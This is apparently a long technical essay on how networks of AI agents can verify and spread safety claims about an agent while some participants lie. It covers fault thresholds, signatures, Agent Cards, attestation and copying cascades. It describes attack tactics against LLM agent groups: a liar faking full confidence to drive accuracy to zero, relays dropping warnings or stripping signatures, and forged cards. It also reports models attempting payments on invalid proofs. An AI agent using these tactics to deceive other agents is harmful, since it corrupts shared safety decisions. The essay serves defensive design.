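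Three liars can convince everybody directly in a fully linked network. In a sparser network, they may at first convince only one honest agent, D, which has links to all three. D then passes the claim on in good faith. Another agent, E, has links to two of the liars and to D, so D gives it the third source it needs to be convinced. E then becomes another source for its own neighbours.

When t = 3, two liars deceive nobody, but adding a third may deceive the whole network, and honest agents would then make most of the false endorsements. A designer who chooses this value therefore has to be confident that no more than two agents are faulty. That is hard to know when one party can register many identities, or when agents built on the same model may make the same mistake.

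### The price of waiting

True claims have to pass the same test, so Malkhi and colleagues assume that at least t honest participants receive each update directly. If t = 3 and the issuer tells only A and B that R is safe, the clearance goes no further. Likewise, if only one agent sees R make a payment without approval, it can't alert the rest of the network.

Even with enough initial sources, claims start to spread slowly. Suppose α honest agents know the claim at the start, and each informed agent sends F messages per round. Every new acceptance uses up at least t messages, so the number of informed agents can grow by a factor of at most 1 + F/t per round. Reaching n agents therefore takes at least

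(t / F) ln(n / α)

rounds. With one message each per round, ordinary gossip can double the number of informed agents each round. With t = 3, the number can grow by at most a third.

This bound assumes that agents aim their messages perfectly. If they choose recipients at random, the early messages go to many different agents, and few agents collect three of them. If four of 100 agents know the claim and each sends one message per round, ordinary gossip would inform nearly four more agents in the first round. With t = 3, the expected number of new acceptances takes about 15 rounds to reach one.

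After that, acceptance spreads faster, because each participant that accepts becomes another source. Malkhi and colleagues show that doubling the initial number of informed participants takes the same order of time as informing all the rest. Their plot for 100 participants is nearly flat at first and then climbs steeply.

The slow start protects against false claims, but it also delays urgent true ones. If R's developer releases version 2 and the issuer warns four agents that version 2 can pay without approval, most of the network will keep trusting R for those 15 rounds. Agents could require fewer sources for warnings than for clearances. With a threshold of one, warnings travel as fast as ordinary gossip, but a single liar can get a rival shunned. A threshold of two stops a lone liar and still spreads warnings faster than a threshold of three.

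An update can also spread faster if the issuer tells more agents at the start, or if agents send messages through a central group. Malkhi and colleagues arrange participants in a tree of groups, and everyone sends part of their messages to the group at the root. This is much faster when few participants know the update at first, but each root member receives a number of messages proportional to the size of the network. They prove that, for large enough t, the delay multiplied by the load on the busiest participant is at least on the order of tn/α. If the issuer tells ten times as many agents at the start, that limit falls tenfold.

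### Rules that use only local knowledge

In a network of thousands of agents, nobody is likely to know how many lie in total, but an agent may have a better idea of how many of its own neighbours could be lying. Distributed computing has a version of the fault threshold for this situation, which assumes that each honest agent hears from at most f lying neighbours, however many liars the network contains.

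The Certified Propagation Algorithm assumes this local limit. An agent accepts a verdict if it receives it directly from the issuer or if f + 1 of its neighbours have sent it the same verdict. It then sends the verdict to its own neighbours once and stops. If the local limit holds and the issuer is honest, no honest agent accepts a false verdict, because at most f of its neighbours are lying.

The true verdict can still fail to reach some honest agents. *Broadcast Using Certified Propagation Algorithm in Presence of Byzantine Faults* (Tseng, Vaidya and Bhandari, 2012) gives the exact condition under which it reaches them all. For any set of liars that the local limit allows, and any way of dividing the other agents into a group that includes the issuer and a group that doesn't, some agent in the group without the issuer must hear either from the issuer directly or from f + 1 agents in the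 issuer's group. If this fails for some division, nobody in the group without the issuer will ever accept the verdict, even if everyone in the issuer's group knows it.

How many liars a network can withstand depends heavily on where they are. Suppose 999 agents stand in a line. The issuer tells the first three directly, and each later agent hears from the three before it. With f = 1, two matching reports are enough for an agent to accept a verdict. If no three agents in a row include more than one liar, every honest agent after the first three hears at least two true reports, and the verdict reaches the end of the line. Liars spaced this way can make up a third of the agents without deceiving any honest agent.

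If only agents 1 and 2 lie, agent 3 still knows the truth from the issuer, but agent 4 hears two false reports and one true one, so it accepts the false verdict. Agent 5 then hears false reports from agents 2 and 4, and agent 6 hears them from agents 4 and 5. From there on, every report is false. Two adjacent liars therefore deceive 996 honest agents, while 333 liars spread evenly along the line would deceive none.

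If the agents don't know f, they can run the algorithm for every possible value at once and keep the answer from the highest value that gives one. Setting the threshold too high can stop an agent from deciding, but it can't make the agent accept a false verdict. Tseng and colleagues prove that this method works on any network that can tolerate the true f. They also note that a very similar condition determines whether a cascade reaches everyone in a network where nobody lies.

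Some claims are numbers, such as an estimate of how risky R is. If agents repeatedly average their estimates with their neighbours', one agent that never changes its own can pull everyone to its value. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (Zhang and Sundaram, 2011) describes a rule in which each agent, before averaging, discards up to f of the highest values above its own and up to f of the lowest values below it. On a suitable network, the honest agents then converge on a value within the range of their starting estimates. Liars can still move the result within that range, so the protection is weak if the honest estimates of R's risk run from 2 to 9 out of 10.

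Connectivity is a poor guide to which networks are suitable. One example is a network of two groups of ten agents, where each agent is linked to everyone else in its own group and to one partner in the other. The connectivity is 10, enough for Dolev's method to withstand four liars. But if one group starts with a low estimate of R's risk and the other with a high one, each agent has only one neighbour that disagrees with it. With f = 1, the agent discards that neighbour's value as a possible lie, so the groups never converge, even if nobody is lying.

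Zhang and Sundaram therefore propose a different measure. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group includes an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. The network made of the two groups of ten is only 1-robust. R-robustness measures how much outside evidence reaches an individual agent at one time, which is what matters when agents filter reports locally. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) developed the approach for agents that have only local information and face worst-case security breaches.

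Networks with hubs can still be robust. Zhang and Sundaram show this for networks grown by preferential attachment, in which newcomers tend to link to members that are already popular, provided each newcomer makes several links. An agent that follows only one popular account gets no protection from the rest of the network.

### Whether language models can follow the rules

All these guarantees apply to participants that follow a fixed procedure. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement by discussion. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents, running on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, had up to 50 rounds to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with its own number, saw all the proposals, and had no reason to prefer one number to another.

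Only 41.6% of the first 600 runs, which included no liars, ended in valid consensus, meaning that every agent held the same number and one of them had started with it. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Most of the groups that failed ran out of rounds, and few settled on an invalid number.

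The agents all saw the same honest proposals, so a rule such as "take the smallest number" would have produced agreement in one round. They had all the information they needed but lacked a procedure that they all followed. This suggests leaving the counting to ordinary software. A language model can read a message and work out what it claims about R, and a short program can check whether t different senders have made the same claim.

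Warning the agents about liars also made agreement less likely. The larger model reached valid consensus in 75.4% of runs when the prompt didn't mention malicious agents, and in 59.1% when it said there might be some, although there were none. Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to groups of eight honest agents. Agreement became rarer still, and the groups again mostly stalled.

Liars might still be able to deceive language models, not just delay them. The liars in this game had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't use the tactic behind the 3f + 1 bound. The number also had no true value, so the game is weak evidence about whether a group would accept a false clearance. Both models were small, and stronger ones might coordinate better. The stalls probably apply more readily to groups that discuss R's status without a fixed rule, and a group that stalls leaves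 R uncleared even if R is safe.

### Confidence in place of counting

In experiments by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, 2025), groups of seven language-model agents could stay accurate with six faulty members, or 85.7% of the group, whereas the classical bound allows two. In their method, each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence.

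The faulty agents, however, were weaker models and weren't trying to deceive anyone. In one set of experiments, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the six faulty ones were GPT-3.5-turbo. Zheng and colleagues picked ten questions per task that separated strong models from weak ones. Even so, between 59% and 70% of the agents' initial answers to the maths questions were right, depending on the network. If the six faulty agents had lied every time, at most 14.3% of the initial answers could have been right.

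In another set of experiments, with Llama models, accuracy did start at 14.3%, and the method raised it to 100% on a fully linked network. The confidence scores there came from a classifier that Zheng and colleagues had trained to read the models' internal activations, but C can't read the activations of a stranger's agent. When agents stated their own confidence instead, the method did poorly on questions about whether a request was safe to answer. Accuracy rose from 25.7% to 30.0% in a fully linked network and fell from 17.1% to 4.3% in a hub network with a faulty centre.

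Stated confidence is also easy to fake. Because the method averages the confidence behind each answer, one liar that reports 1.0 outranks six honest agents that report 0.9. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tried this attack and compared the method with their own, in which each agent ignores its neighbours' stated confidence and scores their answers itself. The agent discards up to F of the answers that score lower than its own, where F is the number of faulty neighbours it allows for, and then reconsiders its answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for six rounds.

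The table shows average accuracy before and after the agents communicated, in fully linked groups of seven. The averages include the liars, so they can't reach 100% unless a liar happens to be right. The first four tests had one liar, two weak honest agents and four strong ones. The last had three liars and four strong agents.

| Questions | Strong model | Stated confidence | Receiver-side scoring |
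|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o-mini | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

On the AIME problems, a single liar reduced the whole group's accuracy to zero under the confidence method. The liar didn't need a convincing argument, because the method required the other agents to adopt the most confident answer. In the tests with one liar, receiver-side scoring either improved accuracy or kept it within three percentage points of its starting level.

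In the GPT-5.6 Sol results, the four strong agents answered every HMMT problem correctly before communicating. After they communicated, their accuracy fell to 10% with stated confidence and 93% with receiver-side scoring. Scoring prevented most of the damage, but these agents would have done better by ignoring their neighbours. The MATH-500 results are better evidence that agents can learn from one another under attack, because weak agents improved from 42% to 55% and strong ones from 68% to 72%.

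Lee and colleagues count the weak agents as faulty too, so these groups had three faulty members out of seven, one more than the classical bound allows. This doesn't contradict the bound, which applies to agents that can judge a message only by who sent it and what others report. Lee and colleagues' agents could also work on the problem themselves. Their method still uses the classical theory to design the network, requiring the graph to be (F + 1)-robust. This ensures that when agents discard F neighbours, each still has someone to listen to and the network doesn't split into isolated parts.

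The attack was fairly simple. The liars sent wrong answers produced earlier by a weak model and claimed full confidence in them. Lee and colleagues did not test liars that write persuasive but flawed solutions, or groups of more than nine agents. They also warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them.

### Claims the receiver can't check

A safety claim is harder to score than the answer to a maths problem. An agent can check a maths answer by redoing the calculation, but whether "R passed the payment test" is true depends on something that happened when C wasn't there. A real clearance and an invented one can have identical wording, in which case a scoring method based only on the text will give them the same score.

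C could still score claims by how plausible they sound, but that might do harm. If R has a good reputation and nineteen agents repeat an old clearance, a true warning about version 2 would seem the least plausible claim, so C would give it the lowest score and discard it. Lee and colleagues mention that their framework could cover safety labels, but they tested it only on maths and commonsense questions, and their method depends on agents being able to recognise a correct answer.

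Receiver-side scoring could work for the parts of a claim that C can check. C can compare the version in the claim with the version R is running. It can also ask R to make a small payment without approval, in a test account, and see whether the payment tool refuses. These checks take time and cover only the cases C tries, but no number of lying relays can change what C observes directly. C can't check whether the issuer ever ran its test, or what else the issuer found. For that, C has to count independent paths, and it needs three that agree if up to two relays may be lying.

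## What a signature on a safety claim does and does not secure

If the issuer signs its verdict on R, C can rely on one copy with a valid signature instead of counting matching copies. This holds however many relays lie, because a relay can't change the verdict without invalidating the signature.

The issuer of a claim has a pair of keys, a private one it keeps secret and a public one it publishes. Its software combines the private key with the exact text of the claim to produce a short string of data, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the text. If a relay changes "version 1" to "version 2", the check fails, and the relay can't make a new valid signature without the private key.

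In their signed version of the generals' problem, Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge an honest participant's signature or alter a signed message undetected, and that anybody can verify a signature. A signature is only data, so a liar could guess one, but designers can make the odds as small as they like. Liars can still sign for one another, because the assumptions protect only honest participants' signatures. The receiving agent also has to get the issuer's public key from a source that the liars don't control. A relay that supplies the key can substitute its own and sign any message as the issuer.

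### One honest path

A lying relay can still drop a signed claim, so at least one copy must travel only through honest relays. With f liars, f + 1 disjoint paths guarantee this. *Reliable Communication in Hybrid Authentication and Trust Models* (Chotkan, Cox and colleagues, 2024) compares the standard protocols for networks whose layout the agents don't know. They require connectivity of f + 1 with signatures and 2f + 1 without. Signatures therefore let a ring withstand one liar, because C can recognise the genuine verdict when it arrives from the honest side. A hub network still can't, because a lying hub can drop everything.

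The signed protocol also requires fewer messages. Each agent checks the signature and forwards the claim to its neighbours once, so no link carries the same claim more than twice. In the basic unsigned protocol, where agents have to record routes, the number of messages can grow with the factorial of the number of agents.

C can't tell whether a relay dropped a warning or nobody sent one. A relay can also choose among genuine statements. For example, it can pass on a signed clearance for version 1 and hold back a signed warning about version 2. Lamport and colleagues recommend numbering signed messages, because anyone who has seen a signature can send it again. If C receives both statements, it can use the numbers to tell which is newer, but it can't use them to detect a later warning that never arrived.

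An honest language model relay can also invalidate a signature by shortening the signed claim, because the signature covers the exact text. Relays therefore have to attach the original unchanged. Models seem able to do this when the message has a place for it. In the experiment by Zhu, Chen and colleagues in which relays could rewrite approval messages, valid proofs survived in at least 97.5% of cases on route D. The relays there had to use a fixed forwarding format, which probably helped.

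C must also read the signed text, not just a relay's summary of it. Otherwise, C might think the issuer signed "R is safe for payments" when it only signed "version 1 cannot make payments without approval".

### Agreement when the issuer may lie

Three agents, one of whom may lie, can guarantee agreement if they sign their messages, but not otherwise. Suppose the issuer sends C a signed "safe" and D a signed "unsafe". When C and D exchange what they received, each holds two contradictory statements that only the issuer could have signed. Both then know that the issuer is lying, and they can reach the same verdict by following a shared rule, such as treating R as unsafe in that case.

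Lamport and colleagues prove that signed messages let honest agents agree despite any number of liars, provided the honest agents can reach one another without going through a liar. Four fully linked agents can withstand two liars among them, whereas unsigned messages would require seven agents.

Agents can disagree about a signed safety claim if it arrives too late to relay. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) gives an example with one liar, the issuer, and two rounds of messages. The issuer sends nothing in the first round, then sends a signed "safe" only to agent C in the second. C accepts it but has no time left to tell agent D, so C and D disagree.

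*Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982) solves this by having each agent add its signature when it relays a claim. An agent accepts a claim in round k only if k different agents have signed it, the issuer first. C would therefore reject the late "safe", which has one signature in round two. The method runs for f + 1 rounds, so a claim that arrives in the last round needs f + 1 signatures. At least one of those signers must be honest and must have already sent the claim to everyone.

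Each agent relays at most two different verdicts, because two are enough to expose the issuer. In a group of ten, honest agents therefore send at most 180 messages in total. In the 1983 journal version of their paper, Dolev and Strong reduce the total for large groups to the order of nf, where n is the number of agents, without adding a round.

Signatures don't save time, however. Dolev and Strong prove that if up to f agents in a group of more than f + 1 may be faulty, no method can guarantee agreement in f rounds or fewer. This is true even if the faulty agents never lie and only fail to relay messages.

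The method also needs a shared clock. A claim with two signatures counts in round two and is too late in round three, but an agent can't prove afterwards when it received the claim, so an agent that was offline during the exchange can't verify the result from the signatures alone. The method therefore suits agents that a company keeps running permanently better than agents that start only when somebody calls them. C needs it only if C and D have to treat R the same way, not if C is deciding alone whether to use R.

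Agents can agree on a false verdict even when their messages are signed. Signatures expose an issuer that signs contradictory statements, but not one that signs the same false clearance for everyone.

### Routes that a relay can falsify

When each relay adds its signature, C can check the signatures one by one back to the issuer and read the route from them. But *Finding Safe Paths in a Faulty Environment* (Dolev, Meseguer and Pease, 1982) shows that a liar can pass all these checks and still misreport the route.

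Suppose a claim travels from the issuer through A, D and B to C, and B is lying. B receives the claim signed by the issuer, A and D. It removes D's signature, adds its own to what A had signed, and sends the result to C. Every remaining signature is valid, so C concludes that the claim came through A and B only. B can't leave itself out, because C knows which neighbour sent the message and expects that neighbour's signature on it.

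If B removes D's signature, C won't see anything D attached, such as a signed note that R now runs version 2. B can also make a claim look as if it has passed through fewer relays, or hide that two copies came through D. One remedy is for each relay to sign the name of the next one as well. A's signature would then name D, and B couldn't cut D out unless A was lying too.

False routes matter most to an operator that wants to find a few reliable paths and keep using them, which is the aim of Dolev and colleagues' method. In the worst position, one liar can hide two honest paths from the search while staying on a path the search finds. With f liars, the method therefore needs a connectivity of 3f + 1 to guarantee finding one honest path, while sending signed claims over every link needs only f + 1.

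### Whose signature counts

A valid signature shows whose key signed the claim, but C must also know whether that signer is entitled to clear R. Zhu, Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a $100 expense that nobody has approved. An agent may deliver a signed approval without any right to approve expenses. A policy lists the sets of signers whose approval is enough. Even when one of those sets has signed, the money moves only if an agent requests the payment and the payment tool accepts the proof.

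The tool checks the proof with ordinary code. The signatures must be recent enough and cover this particular action, object, version and scope. The signers must include every member of at least one of the sets in the policy, and two signatures from the same signer count as one.

The authority cut is the smallest set of signers whose compromise would let an attacker build a valid proof of a false claim. If the policy accepts any signer set Q in a collection 𝒬, the cut is

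κ = min |Q|, for Q in 𝒬

It is one if a single signer is enough, and two if the policy requires any two of three signers or both of two named signers. When both named signers are required, either can block a clearance by going offline.

Suppose C accepts a clearance for R only if two of three testing labs have signed it. An attacker then has to compromise two labs, and controlling all the relays doesn't help it forge a clearance. This depends on four assumptions:

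- Each signer controls its own key, and nobody can forge or share keys.
- Honest signers don't sign false claims that they have no support for.
- Compromised signers can sign any false claim that has the right form.
- The tool that checks the proof can't look up the truth for itself.

The first assumption may fail without anyone noticing. If one company stores the keys of two labs, an attacker who breaks into that company can sign for both, so the cut is really one. The second assumption doesn't cover honest mistakes. Three labs that use the same flawed test could all sign a false clearance even if nobody had compromised any of them.

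To block invalid proofs, the tool must also check every request. If R can reach the account through a second tool that doesn't check requests, the signatures don't protect the account.

### How language models treat signed claims

To measure how much models rely on signatures, Zhu and colleagues created two versions of each task. The model saw the same claim in both, but facts hidden from the model made the claim true in one version and false in the other, so the model had no way to tell them apart.

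One study, with 24 tasks and 1,008 model calls, compared unsigned claims with claims from an authenticated source that also had delegated authority. When a false claim had both authentication and authority, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the protected action, such as a payment, 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points more often, and Nemotron 3 Super chose it 33.3 to 37.5 points more often. The models' reliance on true claims rose by similar amounts, so a signature of this kind is useful only if the signers are usually right.

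A later study separated proof of identity from authority. It attached different information to claims in 60 tasks and asked each model what it would do. The table shows how often the models chose the protected action when the claim was false. The rates for true claims were within seven percentage points of these.

| Information attached to the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
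|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Unsupported mention of authority | 0.0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Verified identity of the source | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
| Outdated or out-of-scope source record | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.7% |
| Metadata that gives no authority | 0.0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

Verified identity didn't make any of the models more likely to act on a false claim. Claude never acted on one, although its rate had plenty of room to rise. Llama acted on 98.3% of false claims with or without a verified identity, so its rate had almost no room to rise. Nemotron stopped acting when the claim came with a verified identity, and acted most often when it came with metadata that should have made no difference. A designer can't assume that a model will give a signature the right weight, or even that a signature will make the model more likely to act on a claim.

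The tool's check avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It blocked every request with an invalid proof. Nemotron and Llama made such requests in more than half of their trials, GPT-5.4 in 0.8% of its 240 trials, and Claude in none.

Zhu and colleagues also tested ten kinds of defect in the proofs. Only reusing an outdated proof greatly reduced requests in at least three models, by 73.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude and 33.3 for Nemotron. Llama's requests fell by 3.3 points. A model can read an old date in a message, but it can't detect that a signature is mathematically invalid if only the tool has the data to check it.

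Another study varied how many signers the attacker had compromised. Claude never chose the protected action on a false claim when the attacker had too few signers for a valid proof. When the attacker had just enough signers, Claude chose it in 40.0% of false cases under a single-signer policy and 33.3% when two named signers were both required. The rate fell to 3.3% under a two-of-three policy, but Claude also acted on 0.8% of true claims there, so the low rate probably reflects a general tendency not to act. Nemotron requested the action in 40% to 50% of false cases even when the attacker had no signers. The signing policy limits what an attacker can prove, but a model may still act without proof if no tool stops it.

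The check fails once an attacker has enough signers. In 80 tasks with Llama, no false claim led to a completed action when the number of compromised signers was below the threshold, but every false claim did when that number reached the threshold. Llama was the only model tested, partly because the researchers selected models that behaved as expected in a pilot. The result confirms that the check works as designed, but it is weak evidence about how other models would behave.

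All these experiments used claims about approval, but the same kind of check would work for safety claims. A bank's software could refuse to connect R to an account without a clearance from two labs for R's current version, and a forged clearance would fail even if C believed it. The models' percentages apply less well to safety claims, because a lab can't make R safe by signing, whereas a manager with the right to approve an expense comes close to making the approval real by signing it.

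### Agent Cards

Agents can already publish signed descriptions of themselves. In the Agent2Agent protocol, an Agent Card is a file that gives an agent's identity, capabilities, skills, address and login requirements. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows agents to work together based on these declarations without revealing their plans or how their tools work, so C can't rely on the protocol to let it inspect R's payment tool.

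Version 1.0 of the protocol lets publishers sign their cards but doesn't require it. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, clients should verify a signature if the card has one. In practice, a developer may have to turn verification on. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide to one framework for building agents, describes signing and verification as separate options.

Before signing the card, the publisher's software puts it into a standard form, with fixed field order and spacing, so that harmless formatting differences don't break the signature. The client checks the signature with a key identified in its header, as a guide on the Agentic AI Foundation site explains.

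Without a signature, someone who tampers with R's card on its way to C could redirect C's calls to another machine, remove a login requirement or add abilities that R doesn't have. A signature prevents this only if C knows whose key to expect. The signature's header can give the address of the key, so an impostor could publish a false card that points to its own key, and the signature would be valid. C's operator has to decide which signers to accept, where to get their keys and what to do when a key is withdrawn.

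Even on a genuine agent card, R's provider is vouching for its own agent. Specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists required fields that include a name, description, version and skills, and optional fields that include signatures and login schemes. None of the listed fields is for safety test results. The provider could write "cannot make payments without approval" in the description and sign the card, but the signature would add no evidence that this is true.

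The card could still include a lab's test result, since the protocol allows extensions for extra data. C would then have to check the lab's own signature, because the provider's signature on the card doesn't show that a lab tested anything.

### Hardware attestation

A card gives the version that R's provider declares, while hardware attestation can give C evidence of which code is running. Some processors have a protected area, such as an Intel SGX enclave, that stores data and runs code out of reach of the machine's operating system. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a fingerprint of the code loaded there, and C can compare that fingerprint with the one it expects.

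In Chotkan and colleagues' design, one of these protected components can check the original sender's signature, or confirm that f + 1 signed routes share no relay, and then add its own signature to the message. But the component depends on the host machine for network access and processing time, and a faulty host may not use it as intended. For example, R's operator could run an approved payment check inside the protected area but send payments through another program that never calls the check.

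The table shows what C could learn from each kind of evidence about whether R can make payments without approval.

| What C wants to know | Lab's signed claim | Signed Agent Card | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for it | The lab | Usually R's provider | The hardware maker |
| Which version it covers | The version the lab names | The version the provider declares | The code in the protected area |
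| Whether anyone tested R | The lab's word | At most, the provider's word | Nothing |
| Whether R can pay without approval | The lab's word | At most, the provider's word | Evidence only if all payments go through attested code that works correctly |

A signed claim and attestation would be more useful together. If the lab's signed claim included the fingerprint of the code it tested, C could compare that with the attested fingerprint and notice that R had moved to version 2. But many agents send their prompts to a language model on another company's servers. If R did this, the fingerprint would cover only the program around the model, and R's behaviour could change with the model while the fingerprint stayed the same.

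## How agents copy one another into a false verdict

An agent that signs a verdict on R may have tested R or copied another agent's verdict. If enough agents copy, a network can settle on a false clearance even though no agent lied, every message arrived intact, and most agents' own checks gave the right answer.

Economists have described two ways people can copy one another into a false verdict. People may decide in turn, each seeing the earlier verdicts, or they may all hold estimates and repeatedly move them towards their neighbours'.

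### Deciding in turn

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explained how people who only want to be right can copy one another into a mistake. Banerjee published a similar model the same year. An information cascade begins when an agent's best choice does not depend on its private signal.

Suppose R is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and agents decide one at a time whether to clear it. Each agent runs its own check, which is right 70% of the time, independently of the other checks. Each agent also sees all the earlier verdicts, but not the check results behind them. If its evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own check.

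Agent 1 has only its own check to go on, so its verdict reveals the result of that check. If agent 2's check agrees, it gives the same verdict. If not, the evidence is tied and agent 2 follows its own check, so its verdict reveals its result too. Suppose both clear R. Agent 3 then knows of two clean checks, which outweigh its own even if it finds a problem, so it clears R whatever its check shows. Agent 4 knows this and learns nothing from agent 3's verdict. It faces the same choice as agent 3 and clears R, as does every later agent.

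If agents 1 and 2 disagree, their verdicts cancel out and agent 3 starts afresh. Both checks in a pair are right with probability 0.49 and wrong with probability 0.09, and they disagree with probability 0.42. Copying starts with the first pair that agrees, when one verdict leads by two. The copied verdict is therefore wrong with probability

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 15.5%

On average, only about 3.4 agents act on their own checks before the copying starts. A thousand clearances produced this way are only slightly more reliable than a majority vote of five independent checks, which would be wrong 16.3% of the time. If R is unsafe and the network has cleared it, about 70% of the later agents get a check result indicating that R is unsafe, but none of them acts on it.

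The order of the results also matters. If the first four checks come out safe, safe, unsafe, unsafe, everyone clears R, but if the same results come in reverse order, everyone rejects it.

In the 1992 model, undecided agents toss a coin, which raises the error rate to 24.7%. Agent 2 therefore sometimes copies agent 1 even when its own check gave the opposite result, so agent 3 can't tell whether two matching verdicts come from two checks or one.

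### Caution, reputation and skipped checks

These figures treat both mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that agents use R only if they are at least 90% sure it is safe. One clean check makes agent 1 only 70% sure, so it refuses R whatever the result. Agent 2 learns nothing from that refusal, so it refuses too, as does every later agent. This threshold prevents false clearances but also shuts out every safe agent, even if a thousand checks come back clean.

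A slightly better tester can make the network less accurate. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, describes a case in which the first agent to decide has better evidence than the rest. If agent 1's check is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, agent 2 does best to copy agent 1 even when its own check disagrees. The same is true of every later agent, so the shared verdict is wrong 29% of the time. The survey recommends letting the best-informed decide later, and mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority. A platform could hold back its most trusted lab's verdict until the others had reported.

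Agents that can choose when to decide may create this problem. The best-informed agent gains least from waiting, so it acts first and the others copy it. Checks also cost money, and an agent that would copy the others anyway has no reason to pay for one. If the first agent was wrong, later agents may therefore never produce the evidence that would have exposed the mistake.

Giving agents more options doesn't necessarily prevent a false verdict. In Banerjee's model, agents choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which yields a reward, and they can still all settle on a wrong one. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) applies the lead-of-two rule to agents that compare options in pairs, where copying can lock in the outcome of each comparison separately.

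### What breaks a cascade

A little new evidence can break even a large cascade. Suppose a thousand agents have cleared R, and then a lab publishes a 70% reliable test that R failed. This cancels one of the two clean checks behind the cascade, so the evidence is again evenly balanced for the next agent whose own check fails, and that agent follows its own check. But this works only if agents know that most of the verdicts are copies. An agent that mistook 20 copied clearances for 20 tests would need 19 published failures before its own check could change its verdict.

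Very strong private evidence can also end a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues' survey describes Smith and Sørensen's result that agents eventually learn the truth if and only if there is no limit to how convincing a private signal can be. Without such a limit, an agent will eventually have strong enough evidence to go against the others, however many have made the same mistake. Later agents can infer from its choice that its evidence was strong, and follow it.

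An agent might see R make a payment without approval, which would be close to proof that R is unsafe. No test can prove as conclusively that R is safe, and agents that refuse to work with R never see it behave well, so false alarms are probably harder to overturn than false clearances. A false clearance may still take a long time to correct if the decisive evidence is rare, and the correction can fail if other agents dismiss a lone objector as mistaken or dishonest.

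Agents can avoid the problem by reporting their evidence as well as their verdicts. If 21 agents shared their check results and took the majority, they would be wrong only 2.6% of the time. Reporting a precise probability can also work. After two clearances, agent 3 would put the chance that R is safe at 93% if its own check was clean and 70% if it wasn't, so later agents could work out the check result from its report. They couldn't do this if agent 3 used a form whose top grade covers everything above 60%, because both probabilities would get the same grade.

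In *When Truth Is Distributed*, groups of language-model agents that honestly shared their local evidence could recover the facts. Adding observers with no first-hand evidence weakened agreement on a false answer, but left the group uncertain rather than correct.

Pooling evidence works only if the checks fail independently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation of 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong answer, so what matters for R is how often two checks fail on the same agent. If they always fail together, the network is wrong 30% of the time, and each agent's own check appears to confirm the mistake.

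The table compares these cases. Each check is right 70% of the time unless the table gives another figure.

| How the agents decide | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|
| In turn; undecided agents follow their own check | 15.5% |
| In turn; undecided agents toss a coin | 24.7% |
| In turn; agent 1's check is right 71% of the time | 29.0% |
| In any way; all the checks fail together | 30.0% |
| By majority of 21 independent check results | 2.6% |

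### Whether language models copy this way

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) put nine language models in nearly the same position as the agents checking R. Each model received a private clue and the verdicts of one to three advisers, then chose between two diagnoses, two legal outcomes or two kinds of investment. The prompt stated how accurate the clue and each adviser were.

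When the evidence was evenly balanced, the models followed their own clue 61% of the time in the investment task, where clues and advisers were 70% accurate. If every agent checking R did the same, the copied verdict would be wrong about 23% of the time. In the legal task, where clues and advisers were 55% accurate, the models followed their own clue only 40% of the time.

The models also gave others' verdicts too much weight in the legal task. On a scale where 1 is the correct weight, they gave an adviser's verdict about 1.55 and their own clue 0.81. In the investment task, the weights were 0.71 and 0.85. This suggests that agents copy more when their own checks are weak, although the tasks also differed in subject. The experiment didn't test whether models discount verdicts that are themselves copies, which matters a lot once a cascade has started.

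Cascade models also assume that each agent's choice reveals something about its evidence. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment in which four buyers decide in turn whether to buy a product, and some of them know its quality. Some models playing the informed buyers made choices that didn't reliably reflect the quality, so later buyers could learn little from them. If agents' verdicts on R reflect their checks just as unreliably, even the first two verdicts are weaker evidence than the calculation assumes.

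In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024) prove that language-model agents start copying one another after a finite number of steps if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing new evidence. The proof applies to ordinary language models only to the extent that they update this way.

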